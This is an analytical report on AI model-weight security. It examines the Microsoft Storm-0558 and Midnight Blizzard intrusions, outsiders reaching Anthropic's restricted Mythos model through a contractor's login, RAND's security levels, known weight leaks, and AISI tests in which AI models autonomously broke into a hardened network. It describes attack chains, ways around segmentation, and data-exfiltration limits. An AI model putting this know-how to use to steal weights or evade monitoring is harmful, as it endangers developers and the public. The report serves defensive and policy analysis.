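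The absence of a known theft is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose six developers each had a 5% chance per year of having their weights stolen. The chance of no thefts over three years would still be about 40%. Even at 10% per year, it would be about 15%. A developer might also not notice a theft.

The attackers also differ. Most of the incidents behind these studies were the work of people looking for easy targets, who will leave a well-kept network for a neglected one, but a state that wants a particular company's model has no reason to move on. Liu and colleagues wrote that their method wasn't aimed at highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives, and gave the 2014 breach of Sony Pictures as an example. Their program would have flagged Sony anyway, with a score of 0.90 against a threshold of 0.85. Poor upkeep may therefore help state attackers too, but Sony is only one case, and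 the program also flagged a tenth of the organisations that had no reported incident.

A low risk score would be even less reliable against an intelligence service, which could break into a company with no visible lapses. Good upkeep removes the easy ways in, and that may be enough to stop a criminal who has many other targets. But an intelligence service can spend months looking for a harder way in, bribe an employee or use a flaw that nobody else has discovered. State-backed hackers have broken into Microsoft, which has far more security staff than any AI start-up.

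## Can an ordinary lapse open the way to a company's most valuable assets?

Statistical studies of breaches treat a lapse mainly as a sign of how careful an organisation is, but a lapse can also be a step in an attack, as when an intruder finds an exposed password and uses it. A forgotten account is as useful to an intruder at a careful company as at a careless one, if it gives the same access. Once a company changes a leaked password, intruders can no longer use it, but the leak is still evidence about the people who let it happen.

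Microsoft's storage link and DeepSeek's open database both exposed credentials, so either could have been a step in an attack, though nobody has shown that either was. The best-documented examples of lapses that did contribute to an attack are two intrusions at Microsoft by hackers working for foreign states.

### An old key that still worked

In May and June 2023, hackers got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a group of officials and private experts who studied major cyber incidents for the US government. It linked the hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558,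 to the Chinese government.

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email, an identity system checks who they are and issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail system then checks only the signature, so anyone with the key can make a valid token in another person's name without that person's password. The hackers had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016.

The 2016 key should have been useless by 2023. Companies replace signing keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had automated this for its business customers, but staff still replaced keys by hand in the older system for consumer accounts. In 2021, after a major outage linked to this manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys. It had planned to retire the 2016 key that March but didn't, and it had no alert for keys that were too old.

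Even a working consumer key should not have opened government mailboxes, because consumer and business keys came from separate systems. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how that separation failed. In 2018 the company began publishing information about both kinds of key in one place, because customers wanted applications that worked with both. Its code library checked that a signature was genuine, but not that it came from the right kind of key. The mail system's developers, who adopted the shared source in 2022, assumed that the library made both checks. The fault in ChatGPT's cache had a similar origin, since each layer of software relied on the other to make a check.

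Together, the two failures gave the hackers access to practically any mailbox in Microsoft's cloud email service. The State Department detected the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, because it had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own rule, known as Big Yellow Taxi, to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft within about a day. Microsoft's own scanner had also flagged the researchers' storage link, but that warning didn't lead to a fix.

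Microsoft's explanation of how it lost the key changed. In September 2023 the company wrote that it had finished its investigation. According to the company, the signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory that mistakenly included the key. Staff moved the snapshot from an isolated network to the corporate network to investigate the crash, and Microsoft's scanners missed the key. The hackers later took over the account of an engineer who could open the file. Microsoft had no logs of the theft itself, but called this the most probable explanation.

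Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never found a snapshot containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board this in November, but corrected its public account only in March 2024, after the Board repeatedly asked when it would. Microsoft still thinks the most likely explanation is that operational errors let the key leave its secure environment and the hackers reached it through an engineer's account. The Board concluded that Microsoft does not know how or when the hackers got the key. The company had drawn up 46 hypotheses, one of which involved a quantum computer, and was still investigating nine months after the intrusion was discovered.

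The hackers did take over the engineer's account, and this began with another ordinary lapse. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had compromised the engineer's computer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer a login to its own network without detecting the problem. In 2021 the hackers used this access to read internal documents, apparently looking for information on how Microsoft verifies its users. But Microsoft has no direct evidence that this intrusion led to the theft of the key. It connects the two mainly because it knows of no other time the group got into its network. The engineer's computer is therefore only a suspected step in the attack on the mailboxes, unlike the old key and the missing check, which are established.

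If Microsoft's leading hypothesis is right, segmentation failed because Microsoft's own staff moved the key out of the isolated network. The hackers would not have needed to break into the identity system itself, and Microsoft found no sign that they did.

### From a test account to the executives' email

The second intrusion began in late November 2023. Microsoft calls the hackers Midnight Blizzard, and the American and British governments identify them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They tried a few likely passwords on a limited number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid setting off alarms. One password worked on an old test account that had no second login check, such as a code sent to a phone. Microsoft (2024) told other organisations in guidance that its current rules would have required that check on a new account, but the company had not applied the requirement to all its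 older systems.

A test account should be almost worthless to an intruder, but the hackers also found an old test application that still had extensive access to Microsoft's real corporate network. They used it to open the mailboxes of senior executives and of staff in the security and legal departments. They were initially looking for what Microsoft knew about their own group, Midnight Blizzard.

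Microsoft (2024) disclosed the intrusion on 19 January 2024, a week after detecting it, and said it had no evidence that the hackers had reached customers' systems, production systems, source code or AI systems. Seven weeks later, Microsoft (2024) reported that the hackers had used information from the stolen email to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. Its new assurance covered only the customer-facing systems it hosted and didn't mention AI systems.

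Some of the stolen messages contained passwords or other secrets that customers and Microsoft had sent each other. According to CISA's *ED 24-02*, an emergency directive to federal agencies, the hackers were using these secrets to try to enter customers' systems. CISA ordered the affected agencies to replace any compromised credentials and called the theft a "grave and unacceptable risk".

The intrusion exposes a weakness in the stakes view, which holds that companies sensibly spend less on protecting less valuable systems. A company can safely give a test account weak protection only if attackers can't use it to reach more valuable systems. At Microsoft, attackers got from a test environment to executives' email, and from there to source code. Anyone ranking these systems only by what they contained would have rated the test account the least valuable.

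The weak password was probably the lesser of the two mistakes. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has an 80% chance of getting a login at a company, however careful the company is, and a 5% chance of reaching the most valuable systems from there. The overall chance is 4%. A guessable password that makes the first step certain raises this only to 5%. If instead an application with too much access raises the chance of the second step to 50%, the overall chance rises to 40%. The figures are invented, but the reasoning applies to any attacker who can usually find a way in. Lapses deep inside a network matter most against such an attacker, but the lapses outsiders can see are mostly at the edge.

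An attacker who could otherwise get a login only 2% of the time would gain enormously from a guessable password. Lapses in a company's outer defenses therefore greatly increase the number of less capable attackers who could attempt the later steps.

### How the Review Board judged Microsoft's culture

The Cyber Safety Review Board went beyond the chain of events in the first intrusion and concluded, on seven grounds, that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul. This is the fullest official attempt to infer a technology company's culture from a security incident.

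| Ground | What the Board found |
|---|---|
| Avoidable errors | Microsoft had stopped replacing consumer keys, had no alarm for old ones and accepted a consumer key for business email |
| Failure to detect the theft | A customer noticed the intrusion first |
| Comparison with competitors | Other cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked |
| The engineer's computer | Microsoft connected a compromised computer from a company it had bought to its own network |
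| Slow correction | Microsoft left an inaccurate explanation on its website for six months |
| The second intrusion | Another country's hackers reached executives' email, source code and internal systems |
| Microsoft's importance | So many people and governments depend on its products that it must meet the highest standards |

The Board wrote that any one of these failings might be understandable, but that together they pointed to a failure of culture. Some of the failings share a cause, however. The old key, the halted replacements and the missing alarm all came from the neglect of one ageing system, so they count as roughly one failure. The mail developers' false assumption and the unchecked computer came from other parts of the company. That makes about three separate failures, which is still too many to blame on a single team.

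Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone who investigates a successful attack will find a series of failures that allowed it, while nobody counts the safeguards that worked. Storm-0558 has been active since about 2000, and a group that patient may eventually find a damaging combination of faults at any company of Microsoft's size.

The Board's best answer to this is its comparison with competitors. Google researchers have linked Storm-0558 to a wave of attacks in 2009 on Google and more than 20 other companies. The Board found that other large cloud providers had since rebuilt their identity systems with such attackers in mind. Where possible, Google now replaces keys automatically and records the tokens it issues, so that its systems can reject any others. Amazon signs each request in a way that authorises only one specific action. Any of several such measures could have stopped the 2023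 intrusion or exposed it earlier.

People arguing over the ChatGPT bug had no such comparison. The Board's comparison shows that the precautions were practical and that companies facing the same attackers had taken them, although it covers only a few companies and relies heavily on what they told the Board about themselves.

Microsoft's decision to stop replacing keys is also unusually direct evidence of its culture. In most cases, people have to infer a company's priorities from an accident. Here, Microsoft accepted the risk of keeping old keys in use for two years rather than risk another outage, and it did not build a replacement system in that time.

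The other grounds are less useful for judging how careful Microsoft was. The slow correction is mainly evidence about candour, and the Board had not investigated the second intrusion. Microsoft's importance is a reason for the company to be careful, not evidence of how careful it was, but it still affected the verdict because it set the standard. South Korea's privacy commission had judged OpenAI by ordinary practice, whereas the Board asked whether Microsoft's precautions matched the number of people who depended on them. An AI company that guards a dangerous model could easily meet the commission's standard without meeting the Board's.

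The Board said Microsoft cooperated fully, but Microsoft at first called the errors in its inaccurate explanation "not material". The Board replied that customers can't judge their own risk properly if they wrongly think a company has found and fixed the cause of a theft. By then, Microsoft had replaced its signing keys, corrected the faulty check and improved its monitoring. It had also announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023.

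After the second intrusion, Microsoft went further, saying that the traditional balance between security and business risk was no longer sufficient and promising to apply its current standards to old systems even where this disrupted the business. In saying so, Microsoft came close to conceding what the Board later wrote about its priorities. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, credits Microsoft in the post *Cyber Safety Review Board* with a significant effort to clear away outdated technology. The second intrusion is weak evidence against the initiative, because both began in the same month and no company of that size could have found every old account in a few weeks.

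The Board's finding also makes the researchers' storage link look less like an isolated mistake. The link was public from 2020 to 2023, the same years in which Microsoft left the old key valid and connected the compromised computer. Different teams were responsible for each lapse, as one would expect if carefulness is a company-wide trait.

### How outsiders reached a restricted AI model

The closest known case at an AI company concerns Claude Mythos, the model whose draft announcement Anthropic left in an open file store in March 2026. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had billed the model as too dangerous to release. In April, Anthropic announced that a limited number of companies would get access for testing. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum started using the model on the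 day of the April announcement and had used it regularly since.

The group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model needed a login and the model's location online. SiliconANGLE reported that one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group used that person's credentials. According to IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), the group guessed the location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models and from details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up.

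There is good evidence that the group got in, because Bloomberg's anonymous source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration proves less about how the group got in, so that part of the story depends more on the source's word. Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied the access. It said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment, and that it saw no sign of the activity spreading beyond the supplier or affecting its own systems. The group was apparently still using the model when Bloomberg published the story, so any monitoring Anthropic had in place had not stopped them.

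The contractor's login was probably a more important step than the Mercor breach, which may have saved the group some time. A model's location is a poor secret to rely on, especially when it follows a pattern, and someone with a security mindset would assume that outsiders know it. The group had to guess the model's location, which suggests that nobody had assigned this model to the contractor. If so, the login gave access to more than the contractor's job required. That would be the same type of mistake Microsoft made with its test application, though Anthropic hasn't said what access the contractor was meant to have.

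The group used the model but did not, as far as anyone has reported, copy its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. But Anthropic worried about what people could do with Mythos, and someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only the model's answers. The source said the group had not used it for cybersecurity. If so, the group's choice of what to ask protected the public. IANS Research quotes a description of the breach as "almost disappointing in its ordinariness", which is fair, since it apparently involved nothing more advanced than a borrowed login and a good guess.

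### Did segmentation hold, or did nobody test it?

OpenAI says the intruder in its staff forum in 2023 did not reach any model weights, and Anthropic says the same of Cathedral's agents, which got into its business software in October 2026. If segmentation stopped both intruders, ordinary lapses may be much less dangerous to model weights than Microsoft's experience suggests.

An intruder might also stay out of the model systems by choice. In the 2023 theft of officials' email, the stolen key could have opened other Microsoft cloud applications too, but Microsoft believes the hackers chose to limit the intrusion. They seemed to pick their targets carefully, weighing what they could learn against the risk of detection. Their restraint, rather than any barrier inside Microsoft's systems, kept the number of victims small.

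How reassuring it is that a system wasn't reached therefore depends on whether anyone tried to reach it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company's segmentation is weak, that strong segmentation always stops intruders, and that a determined intruder gets past weak segmentation 80% of the time. If an intruder is known to have tried and failed, the chance that the segmentation is weak falls to 17%. If the system wasn't reached but there was only a 10% chance that the intruder tried, it falls only to 48%.

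According to Anthropic, Cathedral first tried and failed to break into Anthropic's own software. This is some evidence that the company's outer defences are strong, but it is not evidence about the barrier between the business tools and the model systems, which matters more once an intruder is inside.

Cathedral had reasons both to test that barrier and to leave it alone. 凤凰网 reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Cathedral wanted to draw attention to the security problems of leading American AI developers, and reaching a model would have drawn far more attention than reading salary details. But Cathedral was working under Anthropic's rules for outside researchers, which a spy would ignore. Anthropic seems to have taken the route seriously. It told federal officials and disabled the affected software until the suppliers had confirmed their repairs. It also said it had found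 no sign that anyone else had used the same weaknesses.

Even less is known about the OpenAI intruder, including whether they tried to go further. The executives also gave their assurance early. Microsoft's first assurance about its source code lasted seven weeks, because the hackers had taken credentials along with the email and kept using them. A staff forum, like email, can contain passwords. If OpenAI's did, the intruder could have come back later through a different system, and the company would have had to work out that the two events were connected.

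The companies themselves could answer the question much better. Their logs may show whether an intruder tried to enter the model systems and failed, if they kept the right logs for long enough. Microsoft had not done so for its signing key. A company can also test this without a real intruder by giving testers an ordinary employee's login, or control of one of its business tools, and asking them to get as close to the model weights as they can.

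## How well are model weights guarded?

A developer that tests its defenses against theft of its model weights has good reason to keep the results secret, because they could help intruders. Outsiders so have to rely on developers' published promises, ratings of those promises and the few publicly known losses. The usual standard is RAND's five-level security scale, published in 2024.

### RAND's five levels

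RAND defined each level by the attackers it should stop. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies and government officials, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They estimated which attackers could use each one, then used those estimates and the experts' advice to work out what a developer would need at each level.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
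|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try targets at random | Two-factor login; access only for people who need it |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets or making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, not on staff computers; reviews of suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; more than one person's approval for sensitive access |
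| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything below it. The top two, SL4 and SL5, differ mainly in how much effort the attacking state is willing to make. RAND thinks the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop. SL5 is meant to stop the handful that those states treat as top priorities.

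The limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being large. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy a two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours. If the hardware lets out only ten megabits per second, the copy takes more than 18 days, which gives the company much longer to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Part of the difficulty is that a popular model has to send answers to millions of people, so the limit can't be too low.

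Ordinary lapses also matter on RAND's scale. The 38 ways to steal weights include using exposed credentials, exploiting badly configured systems and finding a less secure copy of sensitive data. SL2 consists mostly of basic precautions, which RAND wants in place across the whole organisation, not only on the machines that hold the weights. RAND also warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. A company that guarded those machines very well but neglected its office network would therefore fall short of SL3. This is closer to the company-wide view of care than to the stakes view. But RAND offers its lists as a starting point, not a formal standard, so a single open database does not move a company down a level.

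### Where the industry stands

RAND didn't grade individual companies. In 2024, many of its experts believed that many organisations, including some outside AI, already had many of the lower-level measures. RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require, but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others considered that unnecessary or impractical.

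RAND's more recent work is hardly more definite about whether developers have the basics in place. In July 2026, two years after the original report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that the lower-level measures for protecting algorithmic secrets resemble good practice that most leading developers "might already be implementing".

According to the speaker in FAR.AI's talk *Security*, no public source states which level the developers have reached. The speaker also said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was becoming less common. Any developer that allowed this would fall short of SL2, because stealing a laptop could be enough to steal a model.

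Researchers have made more progress on describing the top level than on showing that anyone has reached it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first issued in May 2026, sets out requirements for data centres that could plausibly withstand attacks by the most capable states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design that companies could build now, with proven technology, to run models. But the design allows only limited connections and fixed software, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that serves the public over the internet and updates its models frequently would find those limits hard to accept.

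### What the developers promise

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which attackers it does not promise to stop. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, it began applying a standard called ASL-3, meant to protect the weights from criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most of its own employees. The standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, lasting access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic had widened the exclusion for insiders shortly before the release.

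These exclusions put ASL-3 a little below RAND's SL3, which covers insiders more generally. But Anthropic exceeded SL3's requirements in one respect by limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. It rewrote its policy in February 2026, separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends protection at roughly SL2 for a model that could seriously help with cyberattacks, SL3 for one that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate that research. A model that could seriously help with cyberattacks might therefore be protected against opportunists but not against a criminal syndicate or a dishonest engineer.

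The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists types of security control without matching them to particular attackers. OpenAI said that if a model reached "Critical", the highest risk category, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI considers a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

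An OpenAI model has since reached that category. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model was Critical and had therefore expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical when it launched in November 2026. More testing is a sensible response, but outsiders cannot tell from it which attackers the weights are now safe from.

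The developers also largely control who checks these promises. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 policies both provided for outside reviewers, but such reviewers usually report to the company that hires them, and the public sees only what the company chooses to publish. California bans false statements about these frameworks, but the ban helps only if someone discovers that a statement is false.

RAND has studied how governments enforce security standards in high-risk sectors such as the nuclear and chemical industries. It found that a successful system needs capable institutions, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. AI developers have mostly written their own requirements for securing model weights, and outsiders can see little verification or enforcement.

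### What ratings can observe

The best-known ratings of AI developers cover much more than security. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C in its AI Safety Index, which covers topics from risk assessment to corporate governance. The reviewers relied mainly on published documents and companies' answers to a survey, so they could see whether a company had promised to protect its weights from criminals, but not whether it had done so. The difference between a C+ and a C is therefore almost no evidence of whose weights would be easier to steal.

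Commercial security ratings, by contrast, measure real systems, but only from the outside. Neither type of rating can show how many employees can open the weights or whether an intruder in the office network could reach them.

Someone with access to a company's internal systems could find out how well it guards its model weights. Britain's AI Security Institute has already tested the internal monitors of leading AI companies. Those monitors are meant to catch misbehaving AI models, not thieves, but the tests show that developers will sometimes let a government body try to defeat their internal defences. A similar test of weight security would be better evidence than any of the existing grades, even if only a brief verdict were made public.

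### The known losses

The best-known leak of model weights was that of Meta's LLaMA models, which Meta offered in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on a public forum that let anyone download them. The leak involved no break-in. Meta had given copies to many people whose computers it did not control, so its own security could do little to prevent it.

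In the second case that RAND cites, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Both models leaked from copies held outside the developer's own systems, so the cases are little evidence of how well a company protects weights it does not share.

In the best-documented theft by an insider at a leading AI company, Google engineer Linwei Ding took more than a thousand confidential files, but no model weights. The files described the chips, networks and software behind Google's AI supercomputers. He started copying them in May 2022, pasting text into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. Meanwhile he was working with Chinese technology companies, including one he had founded. In January 2026 a federal jury in San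 Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

Ding's method would not have worked for weights, because terabytes of data are too much to paste into a note-taking app. The case supports the argument that weights are easier to guard than knowledge. But Google started investigating him only in late 2023, about a year and a half after he began copying files. An employee with access to the weights might be able to steal them in much less time, even with a strict limit on outgoing data.

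In a more recent case, still unresolved, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 and accused them of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. Even if the accusation is true, a recorder in a meeting room would capture plans and perhaps algorithmic secrets, but not the weights.

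### Why the lack of known thefts is weak comfort

No developer that keeps the weights of its leading models private is publicly known to have had them stolen. But a theft may go unnoticed, because a thief can copy the weights without removing the originals or interrupting the service. The developer would have to detect the intrusion or the outgoing data, or later recognise its model in someone else's product.

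The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because someone posted the weights online. A state or competitor that stole weights to gain an advantage would have every reason to keep its copy secret, so such a theft is much less likely to appear in the public record than a leak by someone who wanted to share the model.

RAND reports that most of the more sophisticated attackers remain undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If spies had stolen weights five times, and each theft had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would still be a 59% chance that the public had heard of none of them.

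This doesn't show that any such theft has happened. A developer with good logs might have sound reasons to believe its weights are safe, but outsiders would need to see that evidence.

### What AI can now do to a well-defended network

RAND's levels depend on what attackers can do, and AI is changing that quickly. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. According to Constantin, AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy.

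On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the new network in all 12 of its runs, and that GPT-6 Astra, also from OpenAI, had done so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

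*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the test. The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive research, and had separate account systems for its offices, its administrators and its researchers. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Each model started on a computer connected to the network but without a login, and had to obtain a scrambled version of the main administrator's password for the research system, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. AISI had not deliberately left a way in, and the models received no human help. They formed and tested theories about the defences, and built or repaired their own tools.

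Several of the test conditions favoured the models:

- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team or AI system responding to attacks.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The network was small and did not use cloud services, unlike those of most organisations.

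The models also benefited from a router that AISI had misconfigured. The error let a model make its connections appear to come from inside the network, so it could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Specialists had carefully designed and reviewed the network, yet an ordinary configuration error still weakened its segmentation. The result is weaker evidence of hacking ability, because the models might have needed longer, or failed, without the mistake. But it is more relevant to real companies, which often make such mistakes.

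Tests suggest that the models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the most difficult category, Elite.

Zero Energy also did not test whether weights could be stolen. An AI developer has staff watching its network, and an intruder who gained control of a research system would still have to find the weights, get access to them and copy terabytes without anyone noticing. The result is stronger evidence about the early steps of a theft than about the last ones.

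### What cheap attacks do to the cost of a small lapse

A low price makes attacks worthwhile even when they are unlikely to succeed. Suppose that access to a company's network is worth $5,000 to a criminal, and that one attempt takes $2,000 of a skilled hacker's time. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 40%. If an attempt costs $168, a chance of just over 3% is enough. Only the $168 is a real figure, and a real network could cost more to attack than AISI's. But a company with small weaknesses that was once not quite worth attacking can become a target without getting any more careless.

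Constant searching also makes brief mistakes more dangerous. Suppose a company leaves a database open for two days. An attacker who checks once a month has about a 7% chance of finding it, while one who checks daily will find it. The ChatGPT bug and DeepSeek's open database might have attracted more intruders if such searches had been common then.

The so far limited evidence from real attacks points the same way. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported in September that Google's and Meta's models, like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, had reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

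Two months later, the NCSC did report "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that AI gave attackers no new abilities, but that AI had made attacks faster and cheaper and left less room for error at organisations that neglected the basics. Earlier in November, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had similarly warned of "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

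A developer's protection for its model weights can get weaker even if its own systems stay the same. RAND's five levels describe attackers by what they can do. If AI lets a lone hacker work as effectively as a criminal syndicate, defences that used to stop lone hackers may no longer do so. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's work on the levels, expects AI to help less well-resourced attackers in this way and proposes a national effort to reach the highest level.

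Safeguards on commercial models will slow some of these attackers, but only while they can't get a comparable model without safeguards. AISI found in 2026 that two leading models with published weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as private models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held for GPT-6.2 Astra, anyone could download a similar model by about June 2027. AISI cautions that its finding does not predict whether published models will match the most recent advances.

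Stealing the weights would be quicker, since a thief could then remove the safeguards. With those gone, a model this good at breaking into networks would help the thief steal other models' weights.

Developers can use the same models to attack their own networks and find open databases and forgotten accounts before attackers do. AISI has used leading models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. At a few hundred dollars a run, a developer could repeat such a search after every major change. But someone still has to fix each weakness without breaking the systems that depend on it. Attackers don't have that problem, and Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official quoted by Martin, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.
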